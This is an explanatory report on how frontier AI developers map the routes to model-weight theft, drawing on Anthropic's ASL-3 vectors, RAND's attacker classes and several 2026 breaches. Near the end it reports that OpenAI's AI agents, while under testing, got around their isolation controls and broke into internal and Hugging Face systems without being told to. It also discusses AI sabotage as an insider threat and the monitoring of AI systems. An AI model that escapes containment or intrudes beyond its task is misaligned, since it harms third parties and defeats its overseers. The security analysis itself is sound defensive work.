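# Attack-vector analysis for AI development environments: how developers map the routes to model theft and test the map

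## What an attack-vector analysis is and what it protects

An attack-vector analysis is a structured account of how someone could break into an organisation, reach something valuable and steal it. Security teams at banks and software companies were writing such analyses long before large language models existed. At the few companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, the analysis centres on the files containing the model weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

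Developers publish little about how they do this work. One of the fuller accounts is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, released in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. It explains how Anthropic set out to meet its own ASL-3 Security Standard, which calls for protecting model weights against most attackers short of state operations aimed specifically at the company.

### Model weights and why a thief escapes the safeguards

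A language model is a very long calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic, and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions. The program that performs the calculation is short compared with the weights, and much of it resembles code that anyone can download.

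Almost everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could respond to AI-related threats, singles them out because they combine the results of computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements. It says a thief could in some cases use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". The claim is limited to some cases because a large model still needs many expensive chips and people who know how to set them up. Even so, the saving is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

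Financial loss is only part of the concern. Most of the safeguards developers put around their models run on the developers' own servers. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts and replies and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic also does slower monitoring after the fact and checks who gets exemptions. A thief who runs the weights on other machines faces none of these server-side safeguards.

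One safeguard remains in stolen weights, the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, a process called fine-tuning, and Anthropic refers to the "likely ease" of removing safeguards this way. The company doubts that a model with published weights could pass its tests for resistance to misuse.

The misuse that most concerns Anthropic under this standard is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such help mostly consists of long, repeated exchanges over weeks or months, because the work is slow and prone to failure. The developer has many chances to notice such a user on a hosted service, but can't monitor how someone uses a private copy.

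The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks of stolen weights with those of open weights, which a developer publishes deliberately. The risks are similar, but theft is worse because closed models are on average more capable and because a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that pushes a legitimate developer to take precautions.

### The development environment

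The analysis is long because people use the weights every day, so they can't be locked in a vault. Researchers test the model, train it further and study its behaviour, and customers send it questions around the clock.

The development environment is everything used to build and run a model. Staff write code on laptops, at home and in offices, and keep it in repositories, which are shared stores that record every change. Build systems combine that code with software libraries from outside developers to produce working programs. The programs run on clusters of thousands of linked chips, in data centres that often belong to a cloud company, and the weights are stored nearby. Cloud accounts, and the passwords, keys and tokens that open them, connect the parts. Some of the machines belong to partners that host the model for their own customers, and Anthropic requires those partners to keep equivalent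 controls.

Most of these places hold no weights. They matter because each has a legitimate connection to a place that does, and an intruder can use that connection.

### Vectors, paths and phases

A threat model states what an organisation protects, from whom, by which routes an attack could come, and what risk remains after controls are in place. The attack-vector analysis is the part that covers those routes. Anthropic's standard requires the company to connect threats, assets and vectors to one another, and to plan how it will revise the result as circumstances change.

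An attack vector is a route or technique, such as a deceptive email that collects passwords. An attack path is a sequence of vectors that leads from outside the organisation to the asset and out again. A team can review a list of vectors, find a reasonable control for each one, and still miss a path that exploits small gaps in several of those controls.

Paths pass through three phases:

- **Initial compromise.** The attacker gains a first foothold, perhaps a laptop, an account or a server. It is seldom anywhere near the weights.
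- **Lateral movement or privilege escalation.** Lateral movement means going from the first system to others. Privilege escalation means turning limited access into access the attacker was never granted. Intruders tend to alternate between the two, and Anthropic treats them as a single phase.
- **Exfiltration.** The attacker gets the data out of the organisation. An intruder who can read the weights on an internal machine, but can't get a copy out, has not yet escaped the developer's safeguards.

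For a finer division, developers use ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the intruder's aims at a given moment, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. The entries draw on real intrusions, so a team that works through them checks its defences against methods attackers have used. The common names also let staff, outside testers and suppliers compare findings. Because the catalogue relies on observed attacks, it omits methods that no defender has yet seen. Anthropic's standard cites ATT&CK as an example of good practice but does not require it.

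### Anthropic's six vectors

Anthropic considered what it calls six primary vectors. Four belong to the first phase, and the other two phases have one each.

| Phase | Vector | What Anthropic includes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | Employee devices | Malware in files, phishing for passwords, theft of laptops and phones |
| Initial compromise | Supply chain | Tampered software libraries and development tools, attacks on cloud providers |
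| Initial compromise | Physical attacks | Break-ins at offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, coercion of staff |
| Initial compromise | Cloud-hosted infrastructure and services | Attacks on internet-facing servers and programming interfaces, wrongly configured cloud resources |
| Lateral movement or privilege escalation | Privilege escalation | Attackers with legitimate but limited access who extend it to sensitive data |
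| Exfiltration | Exfiltration of sensitive data | Theft over the network, through compromised devices or through third-party services |

Some of the boundaries between vectors are conventions. A break-in at a cloud provider counts as a supply chain attack, while a careless setting in the developer's own cloud account counts under cloud services, although the intruder may reach the same storage area either way. Coercing an employee counts as a physical attack. As worded, the fifth vector also covers an employee with narrow access who tries to widen it, and who starts in the middle phase because they don't need to break in. The list is also coarse compared with the far longer catalogues that RAND, an American research institute, has published.

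The list shows clearly where paths converge. An outsider can choose among four kinds of entry and try another if one fails, but must then gain access to the weights and move a very large amount of data out. Anthropic describes more than 100 controls across these three phases, but the ones designed most specifically to protect weights apply late in the path. Two-party control requires a second person to approve each request for access to the weights. Egress limits cap how much data can leave the secure computing environment in a given time.

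### An invented intrusion, and a real one

The following case is invented, and its numbers are purely illustrative.

The maintainer of a small free library that formats log files loses control of the account that publishes it. A week later, a programmer at an AI developer installs an update to the library that gives an outsider access to the programmer's laptop. This initial compromise combines two attack vectors, the supply chain and an employee device.

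The laptop holds no weights, but it has the programmer's open session with the company's internal tools. The intruder uses that session to reach a shared test server, a step called lateral movement. On the server, a colleague has left a service key, which is a kind of password for programs. The key has much wider rights than its job requires, so the intruder can use it to read a storage area that contains a finished model. Gaining wider access in this way is called privilege escalation.

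The exfiltration phase starts when the intruder begins sending the files, which total 1,000 gigabytes, to a rented machine abroad. If the developer caps outgoing traffic, and an engineer investigates the alarm and cuts the connection after 60 gigabytes, the intruder has only a fragment that will not run as a model. Without the cap, or if nobody reads the alarms, the intruder gets the complete model.

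Every step in this example is ordinary, and blocking any one of them would have stopped the attack. The laptop could have blocked unapproved software, or the storage area could have required a second person's approval. But an intruder who is blocked at one step can look for a substitute, so relying on a single control, however good, is risky.

Real attacks have followed chains like this. In October 2026, intruders misused internal credentials at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. One of its customers was Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026), Cursor traced its own breach to an access key compromised at Fireworks, which let the attackers reach several internal systems and customer data.

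The security engineer Marc David, in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), reconstructed the steps from the companies' notices. The key gave access to a store of records left by coding agents. Those records contained further credentials that nobody had removed, and the credentials led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cursor's marketplace served it for about eleven hours. Such an extension runs on programmers' own machines, so the tampered version could have opened further attack paths.

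Another customer, Uber, reported that an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and that its alerts never fired. David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all the customers' incidents.

### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. It noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

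Two incidents in the year since then complicate that finding. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, reported an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with public models. In October researchers at the security startup Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. They reached sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that the researchers did not access source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

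Only the Fireworks breach bears directly on the finding. On 9 November, the company confirmed that an intrusion it had discovered in early October affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the last item as incomplete model weights. "Incomplete" could mean partial files or models still in training, and the intruder may have reached the files without taking them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports a second intrusion on 24 October, in which the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and exposed more customer data.

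Fireworks has now publicly confirmed that criminals accessed some model weights. But it hosts openly available models and its customers' own models, and does not train frontier systems. The December 2025 finding still appears to hold in early December 2026 for the complete weights of a frontier developer's model.

It is unclear how reassuring that is, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. A victim can therefore lose its weights without noticing, and a victim that does notice may prefer to keep quiet. Early findings can also change. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but about a month later it reported that the intruders had reached both.

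## Deciding what to protect and from whom

Before listing its six vectors, Anthropic chose model weights as the asset to protect and decided which attackers it would claim to stop. A developer that chose differently would need a different list. For example, photographing a whiteboard may let a visitor steal an entire idea, but it wouldn't help them steal a 1,000-gigabyte file.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

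The techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper are among the most valuable things a frontier developer owns. RAND calls them algorithmic insights. Examples include a new way of cleaning training data and a trick that makes a finished model run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) takes a method that RAND developed for model weights in 2024 and applies it to these secrets. Its ratings are informed judgements based on a literature search and the views of 20 experts, not counts of real thefts.

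Weights are easier to guard than insights because they are large files that few people need to copy. Even the second of RAND's five levels of protection confines weights to servers and bans copies on laptops, which closes off many routes through staff devices. Insights can't be confined this way because they sit in code on researchers' machines, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and people's heads. Some can be stated in three sentences, so a cap on outgoing data won't stop them from leaking. Participants in RAND's workshop observed that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

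Some insights are harder to steal than others. Anyone can memorise a tuning trick, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. An insight is also at greater risk when more staff need it for their work, or when outsiders can infer more of it from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't assume that its most important ideas are its best protected.

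Stolen weights and stolen training methods also differ in how they can be used. Weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips. Using a training method takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, but the same method can be used again on every later model. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it later trained. A thief without the means to use a method could still sell it to someone who has them.

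Stealing better algorithms could save a rival a lot of computing power. RAND cites an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over *t* months, that cuts the requirement by a factor of 2^(*t*/8), or about 2.8 after one year and 8 after two. A rival two years behind could therefore match a given result with an eighth of the computing power if it stole and mastered every technique it lacked. A real theft would yield less, since no single document contains two years of progress.

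Better training techniques do not remove the need for resources, though. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of a model that competed with leading American ones, and RAND attributes the low cost partly to DeepSeek's algorithmic innovations. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

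A developer protects weights by gathering them in a few places and guarding access, but it has to protect insights by dividing the knowledge so that no single person or machine holds all of it, which RAND calls compartmentalisation. The burden on researchers grows quickly at higher security levels. At RAND's second level for insights, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the fourth, the developer restricts foreign travel and reviews what staff post on social media. At the fifth, it bans remote work on the insights and may house researchers on site. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the harm to research.

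A company can lose the knowledge that produced its weights even if it protects the weights perfectly. RAND treats protection for insights as an addition to protection for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A developer can still aim higher for one than for the other, for example at the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard sets a target only for weights.

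### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Both scales come from the 2024 report on model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse them.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
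| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, hackers attacking at random | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops them |
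| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

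The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable, but may count as OC3 when it spends months on one company.

The gap between OC3 and OC4 is larger than the difference in budgets. If "several months" means six, an OC3 operation takes 60 person-months of work and an OC4 operation takes 1,200, which is twenty times the work for ten times the money. The OC4 attacker also has powers that money doesn't buy, such as legal cover at home. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year, so a leading AI company could well be a target of one. RAND makes a noticeably weaker claim about the security level that matches OC5, writing only that someone "could plausibly" claim such a system would stop most attacks.

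RAND acknowledges that OC3 is an odd mixture. It includes both a team of ten professional criminals and a single employee, such as a senior researcher, who may have little money or hacking skill but already has access. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. A developer that adopts SL3 as its goal therefore aims to stop both, but one that writes its own list of attackers can separate them, as Anthropic did.

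### Who the ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company activated its ASL-3 protections. It requires the security standard to address hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

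The policy excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether by combining attack methods in new ways or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Anthropic excludes these groups because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The standard is triggered when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, with weapons of mass destruction. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from that help. Anthropic therefore drew the boundary based on who would become more dangerous with the model rather than who is most likely to steal it. That is a reasonable way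 to ration a security budget, but it works only if the thief keeps the model to itself. A state that steals the weights for commercial reasons could lose control of them, and they might then reach the novices the standard is concerned with.

### The insider footnote

Anthropic rewrote its footnote to the term "internal employees" on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 protections. In the earlier footnote, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since 31 March, the company promised controls against most insider risk, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government.

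Version 2.2 promises controls against "basic" insider risk and excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. The new definitions depend on access, not on skill:

- A **basic insider** does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

Under Anthropic's definitions, an engineer with no hacking skills counts as sophisticated if their job lets them request access. As worded, someone who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions, though Anthropic presumably means to count that person as sophisticated. An employee with no such access is also out of scope if a state has recruited them. On RAND's scale, the resulting scope is roughly OC3 without its most dangerous insiders.

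Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its policy page. Its reasoning is still in the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons scenarios behind the standard involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that defeats the safeguards across the board) is more likely to lead to that than theft is. The relatively few employees capable of theft therefore add little risk. The ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work also triggers the standard. Anthropic says the main danger there is that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

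Critics found this unconvincing. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights, or how many employees have access to one. The number could be high at a company where much of the staff trains and studies models. People later argued over whether cloud partners' staff also count as insiders. Critics also pointed out that hackers routinely break in by taking over an employee's account. Criminal gangs are among the attackers the controls are meant to stop, but if the controls don't have to stop an employee with access to the weights, it is hard to see how they would stop a gang using that employee's credentials.

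That second objection is the more serious one. Anthropic's argument that there are few such employees concerns how many of them might steal the model, but outsiders can target every one of them, and each account is another way in. The argument about large numbers of users is also weaker than it looks, because one stolen copy posted online would give that many people access within hours.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic changed the old wording because it could not meet it. The public record doesn't show whether this is true. The company may have met the stricter requirement through temporary measures that it did not want to maintain. The new footnote narrowed what Anthropic claims its controls achieve, and therefore what an auditor would check them against, but it removed no controls. A researcher who asks for the weights is still subject to two-party control, however the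 footnote classifies that researcher.

### Security targets at other developers

Developers state their security targets in different terms, which makes them hard to compare. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, uses RAND's security levels (SL). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties with weapons or mount serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework instead defines its target by the attacker, and aims to keep critical model information from a motivated non-state actor.

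OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from what a model can do and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It requires safeguards during development as well as at release for a model that reaches Critical. According to a 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, in cyber operations or in AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability.

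That gap became urgent in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing. Constantin (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold and that it required stronger safeguards.

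For models that help novices with weapons, Anthropic's ASL-3 target is somewhat higher than Google DeepMind's SL2. xAI's target covers roughly the same outsiders as Anthropic's. None of the three companies aims to stop a state determined to steal such a model. They disagree about later models, on which Anthropic has changed its position the most.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising state-proof security alone

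Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically would have required at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that structure. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do.

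In the edition effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and to research projects on unusually strong security, which it had launched by April. The industry column lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can replace scarce weapons specialists and for models that can automate the work of large research teams. The same column has a much stricter standard for insiders. For the research-automating models, even people with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

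Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons for not promising all this by itself. First, it quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Second, it argues that if a careful company pauses to build its defences while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the careful company loses influence over how the technology develops.

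The feasibility argument is stronger for SL5 than for SL4, the level that Anthropic moved into the industry column. RAND's 2026 report gives some support for extending the argument to SL4, since it finds that protecting insights at the fourth or fifth level might require government support, and that a company might be unable to take some measures without it. But "might" is much weaker than "not possible". The case for moving SL4 rests mostly on the competition argument, which is about what a company would lose by acting alone.

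Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, conclude that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections but did weaken its commitments on future security. They point out that the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its strict requirements if competitors failed to adopt similar measures. The new policy starts from modest requirements, which Anthropic tightens if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund came to prefer the change because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. However, they worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the public reporting that Anthropic introduced alongside them.

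For attack-vector analysis, the practical effect is that a targeted state operation remains a known attacker against which Anthropic makes no firm promise.

### Whether the classes survive cheap AI attacks

RAND's classes rate an operation by the human team needed to match it. When the scale appeared in 2024, skilled people were the limiting resource, so attackers' ability rose with their budgets. AI agents weaken the link between the two. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, describes AI as changing the speed, scale and economics of cybersecurity. The abilities that help defenders find and fix flaws can also help attackers steal credentials, exploit those flaws and work faster.

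If AI only makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, the methods still belong to the lower classes, but an attacker can try them many more times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attempt to break in has a one in 1,000 chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 who pays $1,000 per attempt gets ten tries, and a chance of about 1% that at least one succeeds. If AI cuts the cost to $10 per attempt, the same budget buys 1,000 tries and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. This assumes that attempts are independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a control that blocks one attempt usually blocks its near copies. Still, a defence that was adequate against ten tries may not be adequate against 1,000.

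Skill may also become easier to obtain. OpenAI describes Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop ways of exploiting them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic used nearly the same ability in 2025 to distinguish the ten or so non-state groups it excluded. If criminals obtain a model like this without its safeguards, that number will be out of date, and Anthropic will have to either exclude many more groups or defend against attacks it had ruled out. An AI agent from Cathedral, a small startup, has already found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours, without the months a crime syndicate could spend.

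The scale can still apply, because RAND defines each class by operations "comparable to" those of a given team. An amateur whose agents do the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation, whatever it cost. But the column of typical attackers goes out of date, as does any policy that defines its scope by naming groups. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly avoids the problem by tying the industry's SL4 recommendation to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. That standard rises as attackers improve, but it is harder for an outsider to check because someone has to decide which attackers are plausible.

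### Attackers that nobody owns

A policy's scope can leave a route to the weights unchecked even when every team follows the policy. In a hypothetical case, a criminal group buys the stolen login session of a researcher who can request access to the weights. Under the 2025 definitions, criminal groups are in scope and such researchers are not. The team that handles outside attackers may treat anything done from a valid account as insider risk, and the insider-risk team may treat this researcher as someone its controls need not stop. If both do, nobody checks whether one researcher's account is enough to get the weights.

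A developer can look for such gaps by listing every plausible attacker, including combinations like this one, and writing a responsible person's name beside each. If an attacker has no name beside it, either the scope is wrong or the company is accepting a risk that no one has approved.

OpenAI ran into a gap of this sort in the summer of 2026, when its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says it was testing its models' cyber abilities internally, with reduced safeguards, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to target.

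No row of RAND's table describes this attacker. It had no employer or budget of its own, and it started inside the network, where the developer had put it. The nearest match is the OC3 insider, and some developers have begun to treat AI systems as insiders. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term that now covers its AI systems as well as its staff. Constantin reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead.

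## Listing the vectors and tracing paths to the weights

Once a developer has chosen an asset and a set of attackers, it has to list the ways those attackers could reach the asset. Anthropic's published list has six entries, while RAND's two catalogues have 38 and 44. A longer list isn't necessarily more complete, because one technique can be split into several entries. A list is useful if the developer can use it to identify every control it needs. The developer then has to work out how an attacker could combine the entries.

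### How RAND built its catalogues

RAND (2024) compiled its 38 vectors from published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and senior employees of frontier AI companies. It looked for evidence that someone had used each suggested vector in a real attack. It could still include a vector without public evidence if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI, or if several experts testified to secret cases, as with a few methods used by states.

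The catalogue covers only techniques that help an attacker get closer to the weights or extract them. RAND therefore left out tampering with training data, which can damage a model but is less likely to help anyone steal it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the list to algorithmic insights in 2026, using a five-part test. A vector had to:

- directly help an attacker to reach or learn an insight
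- be feasible, ideally with evidence
- need different security measures from the other vectors
- differ from the 2024 vectors, or need changes before it applied to insights
- be something that security professionals can clearly tell apart from the other entries.

The requirement that each vector need different security measures does the most to keep the list short. If the same controls stop two techniques, the techniques can share an entry without any loss to the defender. The requirement to differ from the 2024 list is harder to reconcile with the result, since RAND describes most of the 44 vectors as inherited directly from that list.

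RAND says its 2026 catalogue carries over 38 vectors from 2024 and adds six. However, only 30 of the 2024 names reappear. Eight are missing, including password cracking, deliberate backdoors in security products, and model distillation (training a new model to imitate another's answers). Eight of the vectors that RAND counts as carried over, such as seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, had no entry of their own in 2024. A developer that wants to protect weights should use both lists, because several of the missing vectors can still lead to weights.

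RAND warns that neither list is exhaustive. Like MITRE's ATT&CK, both rely largely on known attacks, and few attacks by the strongest attackers are publicly known. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

Developers can ask outsiders to look for missing entries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked their own experts and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to do this. Reviewers can find gaps, but they can't prove that the list is complete.

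### Anthropic's six vectors and RAND's nine categories

Both RAND catalogues use the same nine categories. The table below shows how many vectors each category contains and which of Anthropic's six comes closest. The matches involve some judgement.

| RAND category | 2024 | 2026 | Examples | Closest Anthropic vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Exploiting flaws in software that nobody has updated | Employee devices, cloud-hosted services |
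| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Tricking staff, finding exposed passwords and keys | Employee devices, privilege escalation |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Breaking encryption or login checks | Privilege escalation, in part |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of data | Cloud-hosted services, for wrong settings |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 | Working out weights from a model's answers, prompts that make a model run code | No clear match |
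| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates | Physical attacks, for coercion only |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Eavesdropping, reading signals that leak from hardware | Physical attacks, for surveillance equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Break-ins, planted USB devices | Physical attacks, employee devices |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Tampered code, compromised suppliers | Supply chain |
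| **Total** | **38** | **44** | | |

The biggest omission from Anthropic's list is human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. Anthropic mentions only the coercion of employees, and places it under physical attacks. A team working from the six vectors could prepare for threats against staff but overlook bribes and what RAND calls organisational leverage, in which a seemingly harmless investor or donor later uses the relationship to force access.

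AI-specific vectors are also hard to classify. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a very large number of queries and tries to infer its weights from the answers. Anthropic lists attacks on the programming interfaces used in model hosting, but that wording suggests a break-in, whereas extraction can look like ordinary paid use.

A short list also groups together attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. "Physical attacks" covers both a planted USB device, which an experienced criminal group could manage, and an armed raid. A single rating for the whole vector would be too low for one and too high for the other. However, Anthropic calls its six vectors "primary" and gives only examples under several of them, so its internal threat model may well be more detailed.

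RAND's catalogues group techniques by target, method or the access required, but have no category for exfiltration, the phase in which Anthropic's paths converge. A developer can use Anthropic's phases to lay out attack paths and RAND's vectors to fill in the steps.

### From expert opinion to feasibility scores

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each of its 38 vectors from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and discussed them in workshops. RAND then chose a rough average, setting aside any opinion that known attacks contradicted.

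Each score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with basic protection, equivalent to SL1. The operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. The score also reflects whether the attacker could carry out any attacks needed first and would accept the cost and risk.

RAND is inconsistent about which member of an attacker class its scores describe. A note to the scores refers to an arbitrary member, but the fuller explanation refers to the member best able to perform the attack. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees.

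These are some of the 2024 scores:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure in the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
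| Planted job candidates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the vectors in the top three rows score 3 for amateurs. For OC3 attackers, only social engineering and expanding illegitimate access score 5. Nine vectors score 1 for all three lower classes and higher for at least one of the two state classes, though RAND reports eight in its text.

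RAND uses the scores to assign controls to security levels. A control against a particular vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1, so defences aimed specifically at planted job candidates start at SL4. But a score of 1 can still mean a one in five chance of success, and repeated attempts raise the odds.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and what states can do. On AI-specific attacks, most agreed that nobody really knew. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as likely to change very quickly, so the 2024 scores for these seven deserve the least trust now.

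### Gap scores and the 2026 findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead had experts give yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. RAND combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then calculated gap scores, which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the mitigations. The gaps showed where a draft security level was too weak or stricter than necessary.

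RAND doesn't publish the formula, but an invented example shows how one could work. Suppose 16 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, and 8 of 20 think the controls at a given level would stop it. On a scale from 1 (no votes) to 5 (all 20 votes), the attack scores 4.2 and the controls score 2.6. The gap of 1.6 in the attacker's favour suggests that the level needs stronger controls.

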